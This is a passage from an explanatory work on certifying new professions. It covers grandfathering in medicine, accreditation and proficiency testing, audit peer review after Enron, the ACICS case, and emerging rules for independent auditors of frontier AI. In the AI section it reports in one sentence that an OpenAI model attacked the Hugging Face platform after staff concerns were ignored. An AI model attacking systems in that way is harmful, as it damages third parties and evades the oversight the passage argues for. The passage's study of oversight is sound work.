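Founders of new fields still use practice tracks and still find them hard to close. An ABMS board began examining doctors in addiction medicine in 2017. Doctors certified in another specialty could qualify through 1,920 hours of relevant practice, about a year's full-time work, instead of a one-year fellowship. The board planned to end this route in 2021 but extended it to 2025.

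### Do exempted practitioners do worse?

Family medicine has one of the few direct comparisons of practitioners who entered a field by different routes. *Performances of family practice diplomates on successive mandatory recertification examinations* (1993) followed 711 doctors who had qualified through practice in 1971–73 and 1,233 who had qualified after a residency in 1977–79. The residency-trained doctors scored higher, and scores fell with each re-examination.

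The comparison includes only doctors who kept passing, so it leaves out the worst of both groups. The practice-qualified doctors had also held their certificates for about six years longer and were probably older. The paper suggests that family doctors' work narrows over the years while the examination stays broad. If so, a falling score might mean that a doctor has forgotten skills they no longer use, such as delivering babies. The scores also don't measure how well patients recovered.

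Two papers in the same 2014 issue of *JAMA* measured patients' care instead, but they concern a different exemption. ABIM gave lifelong certificates until 1990, then began issuing certificates that lasted ten years. Doctors certified earlier never had to be examined again, but they had all passed a first examination. The studies therefore don't show what happens if a founder exempts people from that first examination.

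Gray and colleagues' *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) used the cut-off to compare 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to meet the new requirement by 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The groups were certified only two years apart, so they should have been alike in most other ways. The outcome, measured in about 154,000 elderly patients, was hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented.

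| | Before (1999–2000) | After (2002–2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients of doctors who had to recertify | 37.9 | 61.8 |
| Patients of exempt doctors | 37.0 | 61.4 |

Avoidable hospital stays per 1,000 patients per year rose about equally in both groups. After adjustment, the difference in growth was 0.1, and the data were consistent with anything from 1.7 fewer stays to 1.9 more. Costs grew by $167 less per patient per year for the doctors who had to recertify, about 2.5% of the average bill. This small saving might reflect fewer unnecessary tests or fewer necessary ones.

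Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with certificates that did not expire, at four hospitals for military veterans. They found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care over one year, such as how many patients with diabetes had their blood pressure under control. With only 34 exempt doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The odds of a patient getting aspirin after a heart attack, for example, could have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher in one group than in the other.

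Later work has not changed the picture much. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* followed 1,260 internists certified in 1991 and found that those who had kept up their certification twenty years later did better on most measures than those who had let it lapse. But all of these doctors faced the requirement, and the conscientious ones were presumably more likely both to meet it and to order the recommended tests. A recent commentary, *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, cites a review of 33 studies, of which 16 found that recertification was associated with better results, 14 found no association and three found the opposite. It found no tangible evidence that the exempt doctors gave worse care.

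The most worrying evidence for a founder comes from law. Some US states let experienced lawyers from elsewhere join the local bar without sitting its examination. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Mobility* (2024) links these waivers to licence and disciplinary records. The waivers raised the number of experienced lawyers taking a new licence by 38%, but the extra lawyers faced more professional discipline and tended to come from less selective law schools.

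These lawyers had generally passed a bar examination somewhere already, so the waiver excused them only from a second one. They could choose whether to use it, however, and the study suggests that such an exemption will attract people who expect to fail the test. The medical studies could not detect this effect because ABIM's exemption covered doctors who had qualified before anyone knew it would exist. A founder can reduce the problem by counting only experience gained before she announced the scheme, although that would have shut out Daniel even earlier.

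None of this research compares practitioners certified after passing a first examination with those certified without one. We don't know how much harm wholesale grandfathering does, and the evidence on re-examination is no reason to think it is harmless.

### How long the founders' quality lasts

The people a board admits in its first years also become its examiners, so a bad exemption could do damage even after they retire. The earlier example of teachers and trainees showed that the founders' quality fades over the generations, and a similar model of examiners shows how fast. The model's numbers are hypothetical.

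Suppose that 95% of the candidates whom a competent examiner passes are competent, but only 20% of those whom an incompetent examiner passes. Each generation of certificate holders then supplies the examiners for the next. If c is the competent share of the examiners, the share in the next generation is

0.95 × c + 0.20 × (1 − c) = 0.20 + 0.75 × c.

If all the founders are competent, the formula gives 95%, 91% and 88% for the first three generations. If only 30% of them are, it gives 43%, 52% and 59%. Both series approach 80%, the one value the formula leaves unchanged.

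The distance from 80% is multiplied each generation by 0.75, the difference between the two examiners' rates. After n generations, 0.75ⁿ of the founders' influence remains, so more than half is gone by the third generation and about 94% by the tenth.

The speed depends heavily on the two rates. Suppose competent examiners choose competent candidates 98% of the time and incompetent examiners do so only 2% of the time. The difference between the rates is now 0.96, and the founders' influence takes about 17 generations to halve, or 170 years if a generation of examiners lasts ten years. Both series drift towards 50%, but after 17 generations a field with perfect founders is still 75% competent and the one with poor founders has reached only 40%.

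A close-knit field, in which everybody recognises their own kind, is therefore the one where the founder's first choices matter most.

The founder can do better than wait by screening would-be examiners with a check that outsiders can read, such as a record of predicted heating bills. Suppose this check removes half of the incompetent candidates and none of the competent ones. The last column below starts with the same poor founders as the previous column and uses the original rates of 95% and 20%.

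| Generation | All founders competent | 30% of founders competent | 30% competent, with the outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 95% | 43% | 60% |
| 2 | 91% | 52% | 79% |
| 3 | 88% | 59% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 68% | 94% |
| 10 | 81% | 77% | 96% |

By the third generation, the field with poor founders and a check catches up with the field that had perfect founders and no check, and then overtakes it. The check doesn't have to be very good, since this one misses half of the people it is meant to identify.

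It also suggests a compromise for the practice track. A founder can admit existing practitioners generously, because patients need them and excluding them is unfair, but be selective about which of them may examine others. Someone who qualified on 7,000 hours of practice can be certified immediately but not mark other people's papers until his own results are in.

### Signs of an exemption gone wrong

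The most obvious warning sign is a closing date that keeps being postponed. An extension can be justified if the training places do not exist yet, so it matters who is using the route. If most applicants started work before there was anywhere to train, the route is serving its purpose. Once many of them could have trained and chose not to, it has become an easier way in and will draw people away from the training programmes.

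A board should also be able to say how the two groups compare. AAEM holds that practice-track and residency-trained doctors are equals once certified, and that employers should not ask which route someone took. That rule is fair if the examination measures competence well. Separate pass rates and later results for each route, rather than combined figures, would help outsiders judge whether it does.

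A requirement that counts only time is another bad sign. Seven thousand hours of work show that a hospital kept employing a doctor, which is some evidence of competence, but a doctor can make the same mistake for five years if nobody follows up with the patients. The rival board's requirement of ten case reports is a modest improvement, though candidates choose which cases to submit.

Exceptions made after the closing date deserve suspicion when they favour people the board's directors are likely to know. The hundred academic internists may have been excellent, but the doctors left outside had no way to check, and they alleged in their lawsuit that the exception was part of a conspiracy.

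An exemption can also end too soon. The signs are posts that stay empty for years and uncertified practitioners whose results match those of certified ones treating similar patients. Todd Lang, a doctor who replied to Reiter's article, proposed publishing data on how well emergency doctors perform, whatever their training, so that people could see what a residency is worth. He pointed out that residency-trained doctors ought to perform better.

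## Deciding who checks the certifier

Even if a founder has a sound examination and competent examiners, outsiders will still ask who checks her board. According to the regress argument, the checking must go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at a certifier that nobody has certified. No one has tried to build an endless chain, but whole industries use the other two arrangements. Some of these work much better than others, mostly because somebody compares the certifiers' verdicts with answers obtained independently.

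### Accreditation bodies that assess one another

Suppose a town pays a laboratory to test its drinking water for lead. The laboratory is accredited by a national body, such as NATA in Australia or ANAB in the United States, whose assessors visit laboratories and decide which are fit to do their work. No world government oversees these national bodies, so for about 25 years they have assessed one another.

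Two associations used to run the system. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt mainly with laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) with bodies that certify companies, products and people. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced both and launched its own recognition arrangement (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). Members of the arrangement treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so an importer in Japan can accept an Australian laboratory's report without repeating the test.

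The members work from a family of standards published by two international bodies, ISO and the IEC:

| Standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify companies' management systems |

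An accreditation body that wants to join the arrangement goes through a peer evaluation, which runs roughly like this:

1. The body sends in its procedures and its own account of how it meets ISO/IEC 17011.
2. A team of assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies visits its office, reads the files on past decisions and interviews the staff.
3. The team goes with the body's own assessors to several laboratories and watches whether they notice what is wrong there.
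4. The team reports its findings, and the body has to correct any failure to meet the standard.
5. Representatives of the existing members vote on whether to admit it. They repeat the evaluation about every four years.

Regional groups of accreditation bodies do most of the checking, and the global organisation evaluates the regional groups. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* describes the Asia Pacific group as the largest.

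Watching assessors at work is better evidence than reading their manuals. But the evaluators know that their own bodies will be evaluated too, perhaps by the people they are now judging, and every member gains if the arrangement looks respectable. In the earlier calculation, two doubtful bodies that approved only each other raised a novice's confidence by less than one percentage point. If the members relied only on one another's opinions, an importer would have little reason to trust them.

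### A water sample with a known answer

Laboratories also have to take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. The new global arrangement covers these organisers too, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

Here is an invented round. The organiser takes lead-free water, adds lead until it contains 11.0 micrograms a litre, and posts bottles to seven laboratories. The World Health Organization's guideline value is 10, so a laboratory that measures correctly will report too much lead. The organiser gives each laboratory a score

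z = (x − X) ÷ σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the answer the organiser treats as right, and σ is the amount of scatter the organiser considers acceptable, here 0.5. By convention a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score beyond 3 in either direction is a failure, and anything in between is a warning. If a laboratory's errors followed a bell curve with a spread of σ, it would fail by bad luck less than once in 300 rounds.

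Now suppose that six of the laboratories store their samples in containers whose walls absorb some of the lead.

| Laboratory | Result | z if X is the lead added (11.0) | z if X is the middle result (9.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.8 | −4.4 | −0.6 |
| B | 8.9 | −4.2 | −0.4 |
| C | 9.0 | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| D | 9.1 | −3.8 | 0.0 |
| E | 9.2 | −3.6 | 0.2 |
| F | 9.3 | −3.4 | 0.4 |
| G | 11.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

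Six laboratories fail and have to find out why if the organiser scores against the amount of lead she added, but if she scores against the middle result, those six pass and the only laboratory that would have warned the town fails. Organisers sometimes use the middle result because nobody knows exactly how much lead there is in a sample such as natural soil. They can avoid the problem by making up the sample themselves or having a national measurement institute analyse it with a more accurate method. So anyone who reads that a laboratory "passed its proficiency tests" should ask how the organisers decided what the correct results were.

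Accreditation bodies evaluate one another partly on evidence from outside their group. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. Accreditation bodies look at the scores, and peer evaluators then look at how each body responded to bad ones. If an accreditation body approved anyone who paid, some of its laboratories would soon be repeatedly failing tests organised by people it does not control, and foreign evaluators could see those failures.

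Laboratories usually know which sample is the test, though, and may give it to their best analyst. The tests also cover only work on items that can be sent to a laboratory. The arrangement also accredits bodies that certify people, and those bodies have no routine equivalent. An accreditor could build one by finding ten energy advisers, five whose past predictions of heating bills were accurate and five whose predictions were badly wrong, and sending them to sit a board's examination without telling the board who they were. Until someone does this, the circle is much weaker for certifiers of people than for laboratories.

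### Auditors who reviewed auditors

American accountants checked one another without anything like the water samples. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, and an outside auditor examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. From 1977 the firms that audited these companies also reviewed one another every three years, under a scheme run by the profession's own institute, with a Public Oversight Board to watch over it. Firms that had passed their own reviews carried out the reviews of others, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's investigative office.

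Enron, an energy company whose accounts had greatly overstated its earnings, went bankrupt in December 2001. A month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed what it called the most extensive peer review in its history. *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a rival firm, Deloitte & Touche, had looked at 240 of Andersen's audits, made extra checks because of Enron, and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems.

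In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Andersen for shredding Enron documents, and within months the firm was closing. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, so Andersen's fall does not by itself prove that Deloitte was wrong. Deloitte had judged whether Andersen's controls met professional standards, but an expert panel had already concluded that those standards were too vague to test firms well. According to GAO, the panel thought firms with weaker practices could still get a clean review. The panel also wanted reviewers to treat the oversight board, rather than the firm under review, as their client, and the institute refused. The institute told GAO that it had been unable to find performance indicators that were relevant, objective or measurable.

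The oversight board lived on the audit firms' membership dues, and its charter capped its budget at $5.2 million a year. The board told GAO that the cap was the idea of the institute and one or more of the five largest firms. SEC staff had meanwhile picked apart peer reviews of those firms and found what they considered major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored, according to CNN (2002), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American stock markets.)

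Investors learned from restatements that something was wrong. In a restatement, a company admits that its published accounts were incorrect. About 10% of listed companies announced at least one between January 1997 and June 2002, according to a government study cited in the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. People can understand a restatement without knowing accounting, but it usually comes after investors have lost their money.

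### A regulator that answers to the SEC

The old oversight board voted in January 2002 to disband, after the SEC's chairman announced a replacement without consulting its members. Congress was slowly writing its own law when WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97–0, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002.

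The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some people now want to copy for auditors of AI. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) sets out the board's powers to write auditing standards, inspect firms and punish them, subject to review by the SEC. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and the SEC approves its budget, which the audit firms can no longer cap.

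The new board then needed inspectors, and the only people who knew how to inspect an audit were auditors. George Diacont, who had spent 24 years at the SEC, took charge of inspections. He hired two former partners from the big audit firms to help him run them, and three more former partners wrote the first programme as consultants. The SEC Historical Society recounts that by September 2003 they had recruited 20 inspectors, having sought people with at least nine to twelve years in auditing. The inspectors examined four audits at each of the four remaining big firms.

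These examiners had learned their trade in the firms they were inspecting, much as the first emergency medicine examiners came from among the doctors they would certify. PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2004) says that they still identified significant accounting and auditing issues that the firms had missed. The peer reviewers had presumably been just as competent. The difference was probably that the inspectors worked for somebody else and had no reason to worry about who would review them next.

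The PCAOB now inspects every firm with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its best-known figure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these rates for the six largest firms. The 2025 figures came out on 13 August 2026.

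| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| First four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these rates probably overstate how often the firms' ordinary work is deficient. A deficiency of this kind also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong (PCAOB, 2026). The rates at least show that firms can do deficient audits. Results look worse in smaller parts of the business. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

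### Reading a falling failure rate

The drop from 20% to 8% at the Big Four could be good news, and EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) estimates that the earlier, slower decline would have brought the figure only to between 14% and 17%, and puts the odds of so large a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

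The post suggests that the regulator may be responsible for the improved rates. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff. Firms see a draft of each report and can ask the board, and then the SEC, to remove findings, all in private. The PCAOB published a staff study when the rates improved the year before, but it had not published one this time. The post acknowledges that its explanation is speculation built on speculation, but calls a sudden transformation of four firms at once even more speculative.

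An outsider cannot settle this from the published rate, because

published rate = share of audits that are deficient × share of deficient audits that the report says are deficient.

Suppose that in 2024 the reports caught every failure, so that 20% of the inspected Big Four audits really were deficient. The later rate of 8% could then mean that the firms had cut their failures by three-fifths. But the rate would also be 20% × 0.4 = 8% if the audits were as bad as before and the reports had left out three-fifths of the failures.

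To tell these apart, somebody would have to test the inspectors. The SEC could plant errors in a few audit files and count how many the inspectors reported, as researchers now do by planting flaws in AI models. The alternative is to wait for restatements, which may take years.

The rates may soon be harder to compare. The PCAOB's new leaders plan to inspect firms' systems of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Their chairman argues that consistently good audits come from a good system. That is reasonable, but Deloitte was also judging quality controls when it passed Andersen. The board also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality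 Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the same standard in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

So a chain that stops at the state is only as strict as the current government wants it to be. Its advantage is legal power. The PCAOB can punish a firm and bar it from auditing listed companies, whereas the old institute could at most expel a member. Voters, who control the SEC only indirectly, cannot judge an audit, but they noticed Enron and WorldCom, and Congress acted within months. They are much less likely to notice when a few findings are dropped from an inspection report.

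### Accreditation that nobody requires

Some certifiers volunteer for an extra check. ABMS already oversaw the American Board of Emergency Medicine when the board obtained accreditation from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies. Barton (2022), in *ABEM Report to MCEP*, says it was the first ABMS board to do so. The commission belongs to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, whose definitions entered federal law.

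The commission's reviewers are testing specialists, so they can judge how a board writes its questions, sets its pass mark and governs itself, but not whether its approved answers are right. Because they aren't emergency doctors and have no stake in how many there are, their approval is independent in a way that another medical body's would not be.

This accreditation is voluntary, and it is worth having only while employers, regulators and other certifiers believe that the commission is strict. That gives the commission a good reason to protect its reputation, provided that somebody would notice if it became lax, but buyers of credentials often wouldn't. Outsiders should not hold a lack of accreditation against the other ABMS boards, since applying is optional and a board that never applied has not failed.

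### The accreditor that approved Corinthian and ITT

American students can spend federal grants and loans only at colleges approved by a recognised accreditor. One such accreditor was the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which dealt mostly with for-profit colleges. According to Higher Ed Dive, it once accredited more than 230 of them, including ITT Technical Institute and Corinthian Colleges, two of the country's largest chains. The Education Department recognised ACICS, so here too the state was the final certifier.

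ACICS checked colleges much as other accreditors did. A college wrote a report on itself, and a team made up largely of volunteers from similar colleges visited it. Each year the college also reported how many students had stayed and how many graduates had found jobs. The colleges' fees paid for this process, and most of the commissioners who made the decisions were executives of for-profit colleges. Visitors could see whether a college had classrooms and teachers, but not whether last year's graduates were working in the trade they had paid to learn, so ACICS relied heavily on the colleges' own figures for that.

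In October 2013 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, sued Corinthian for false advertising and fraud. Federal consumer regulators later accused it of paying employers to hire graduates briefly so it could count them as employed. In November 2014, after Corinthian had agreed to sell or close its colleges, ACICS put two Corinthian campuses on its "honor roll", according to Student Defense, a student advocacy group. Corinthian collapsed in 2015.

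Others had been gathering better evidence without relying on the colleges' reports. State attorneys general and federal agencies could demand documents, and the Education Department knew from its own loan records which former students had stopped repaying. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica used federal data to compare accreditors, and found that colleges approved by ACICS had the lowest graduation rates and that about one in five of their borrowers defaulted within three years. Default rates are an imperfect measure, because a college can persuade struggling borrowers to postpone payments until the three years are up, but they are easy to understand and ACICS could have looked them up.

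In 2016 twelve state attorneys general asked the department to stop recognizing ACICS. ITT closed in September, and on 22 September a senior department official decided to end ACICS's recognition (Cooley, *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS*, 2016). The Secretary of Education, John King, rejected ACICS's appeal.

ACICS sued, and a judge ordered the department to consider evidence it had overlooked. King's successor, Betsy DeVos, restored the recognition in 2018. Reporters then found that ACICS had approved a university in South Dakota with few if any students or teachers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Accreditor of Defunct Colleges Draws Closer to Biden Termination*, department staff again recommended termination in four separate reports in early 2021, and an official agreed, citing systemic failures to meet federal standards. The deputy secretary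 confirmed the decision on 19 August 2022, almost nine years after California's lawsuit. Associated Press' *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition* reported that 27 colleges then had 18 months to find another accreditor.

In the same month, the department cancelled $3.9 billion owed by 208,000 people who had borrowed to attend ITT. Local 10's *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition* (2022) says the authorities had found "widespread and pervasive misrepresentations" at ITT.

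ACICS (2022) called the decision against it "deeply flawed" and said it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the rules. On 6 September it announced that it would dissolve without appealing. Its complaint about consistency has some merit, since the department had ended its recognition, restored it and ended it again under three different administrations. It may even have followed most of the rules, but Andersen had also passed a review of its procedures.

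The department also performed poorly. It had the loan records throughout, yet it kept recognising ACICS while students borrowed billions of dollars to attend colleges that ACICS accredited. In Goldman's terms, it was close to a non-discriminating reflector, because for years its recognition did little to separate good accreditors from bad ones.

### Judging a certifier from outside

Someone who knows nothing about a field can still ask who pays the certifier. Usually the people it certifies do, even at respectable medical boards, so the fee alone proves little. It matters more whether they can take their money to a more lenient certifier. A listed company can choose its auditor, but it must pay the PCAOB whatever the inspectors find. The colleges ACICS accredited could look for another accreditor if it became strict. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine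 industries that rely on audits and describes auditors chosen by the firms they audit as lenient because they want to be chosen again.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 and cited by Stein and colleagues. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeated measurements.

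The next question is whether anyone ever fails, and what happens to those who do. A certifier that has never refused or expelled anybody either has unusually good applicants or isn't checking. But a certifier with a high failure rate may still be testing the wrong thing, and a low rate is hard to interpret, as the Big Four's 8% shows. Particular cases can help. If a certified firm or college has failed publicly, did the certifier act before newspapers reported the failure? ACICS, for example, gave out an honour despite a year's warning from California.

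The most useful question is whether anybody tests the certifier's verdicts against cases with known answers. Many certifiers have no such test, though one often takes little effort. Suppose a college claims that 80% of its graduates find jobs, and the true figure is 50%. If an accreditor phones 20 graduates chosen at random, about 10 should have jobs. The chance that 16 or more do, enough to match the college's claim, is about 1 in 170. A journalist or a parent could make the same calls if the college shared its list of graduates.

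## Appointing evaluators of frontier AI before a profession exists

Six technology companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to check the safety of their AI systems. No exam exists for such auditors yet, and people in the field have not agreed on what an auditor should know. American hospitals had a similar problem around 1970, when they needed emergency doctors before any board certified doctors in that specialty, but they could at least require a medical licence.

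An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system or audits its developer. Some evaluators only run tests. They might spend two weeks trying to get a model to help design a virus, then report how much it helped. Auditors also check the developer's claims and practices, including whether the company follows its own rule against releasing a model that fails a test. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

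### Six companies and a deadline

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

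1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

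The signatories ask only that the auditor be independent, and the wording quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) doesn't define "independent". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that they name no auditors. The pact is also not legally binding. A company could keep its promise by hiring either a large accounting firm or a dozen machine-learning researchers.

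The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls that work as designed could therefore get a clean report. Deloitte's clean review of Arthur Andersen had a similar weakness.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials met the companies. According to the White House's account in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and will have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for settling the standards they should audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that there is no deadline for finishing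 an audit.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. They will communicate with the government's task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The companies being audited are therefore in charge of the standards, at least for now.

The government does not seem eager to take over. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He is right, and the same difficulty makes it hard for him, or anyone else outside the field, to tell whether the companies are policing themselves well.

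### What three states want from an auditor

Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must give the auditor the access it reasonably needs. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

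According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence" to do the audit, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make any payment depend on the result.

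Under the competence test, a firm counts as competent partly because it has engaged competent people, but the law names no body to decide who is competent. In practice the developer decides, since it does the hiring. If the attorney general objected, a judge would probably have to settle the dispute after hearing experts from both sides, as in the tyre case.

The rules on money are clearer, and a novice could check them, but they let a developer replace a strict auditor with a milder one the following year.

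Legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications late in the process, partly to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and a campaign group called Secure AI. Anthropic will presumably be among the audited companies. Developers can have a legitimate role in setting these qualifications because they know better than most legislators what an audit involves, but they also benefit from an easy test.

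California and Virginia have concentrated on the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes what their legislators enacted in 2026. The Coalition is a campaign group that testified on the California measures and suggested wording in Illinois, so it is not neutral.

- California's SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties, who will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside auditors.
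- California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to study how the state could license such organisations and to recommend a law. The Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

California's register comes closest to a licence, since nobody may practise without being on it. But a register can be little more than a list of names and addresses. Whether being on it shows skill will depend mostly on the standards, and therefore on who sits in the working groups. These groups will do for AI auditors what the emergency doctors' task force did when it drew up the first list of conditions to examine, and it matters just as much who picks their members. Virginia has not yet had to decide anything, including whether existing firms will need to prove their skill.

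### Arrangements outside the United States

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories agree to bring in "adequately qualified" independent evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk being evaluated, experience testing models, adequate information security and a commitment to protect trade secrets. The company picks the evaluator and explains its choice to the EU's AI Office, which can at least compare explanations from several companies.

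The code also allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without an outside evaluator, but it has to treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. This is more honest than lowering the standard until somebody meets it, but it could tempt a company to search halfheartedly.

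Singapore ran a pilot before setting up its programme to accredit testers. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were already using generative AI in their products, and published what they learned. A pilot like this lets a founder see what competent testers do before writing the rules for accrediting them. But testing a hospital's or bank's chatbot is very different from testing whether a new frontier model could help somebody build a weapon.

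Only the international standards already offer a complete chain of certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. National accreditation bodies such as ANAB decide which certifiers are fit to do so, and also assess one another.

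Anthropic obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American audit firm that ANAB had accredited. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that issue such certificates, came out about six months later. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had sensible procedures, which an auditor can judge without knowing much about how the models work. It does not cover what a particular model can do.

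| Arrangement | Who may do the work | Who judges them | Firms already in business |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Any independent auditor or evaluator | The company that hires them | Have nothing to be exempted from |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Firms with "demonstrated competence" and no financial stake | The company, then the attorney general if there is a dispute | Can offer their experience as proof |
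| California | Firms on the state register | A state agency | Have to register |
| Virginia | Not yet decided | A licensing agency, if legislators create one | Not yet decided |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators with relevant expertise and good security | The company, which explains its choice to the AI Office | Can offer their experience as proof |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | National accreditation bodies | Need accreditation for AI work |

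Grandfathering hardly arises in these arrangements because none of them includes an examination of individual auditors from which founders could exempt anyone.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a profession of frontier AI auditors. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep access to information that the company does not publish. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

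That access could include the models' internals, training records, the company's allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. The interviews may matter most. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before an OpenAI model attacked the software platform Hugging Face. An auditor who spoke only to executives might never have heard of those concerns.

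Brundage and his colleagues want every audit to state an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which shows how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word.

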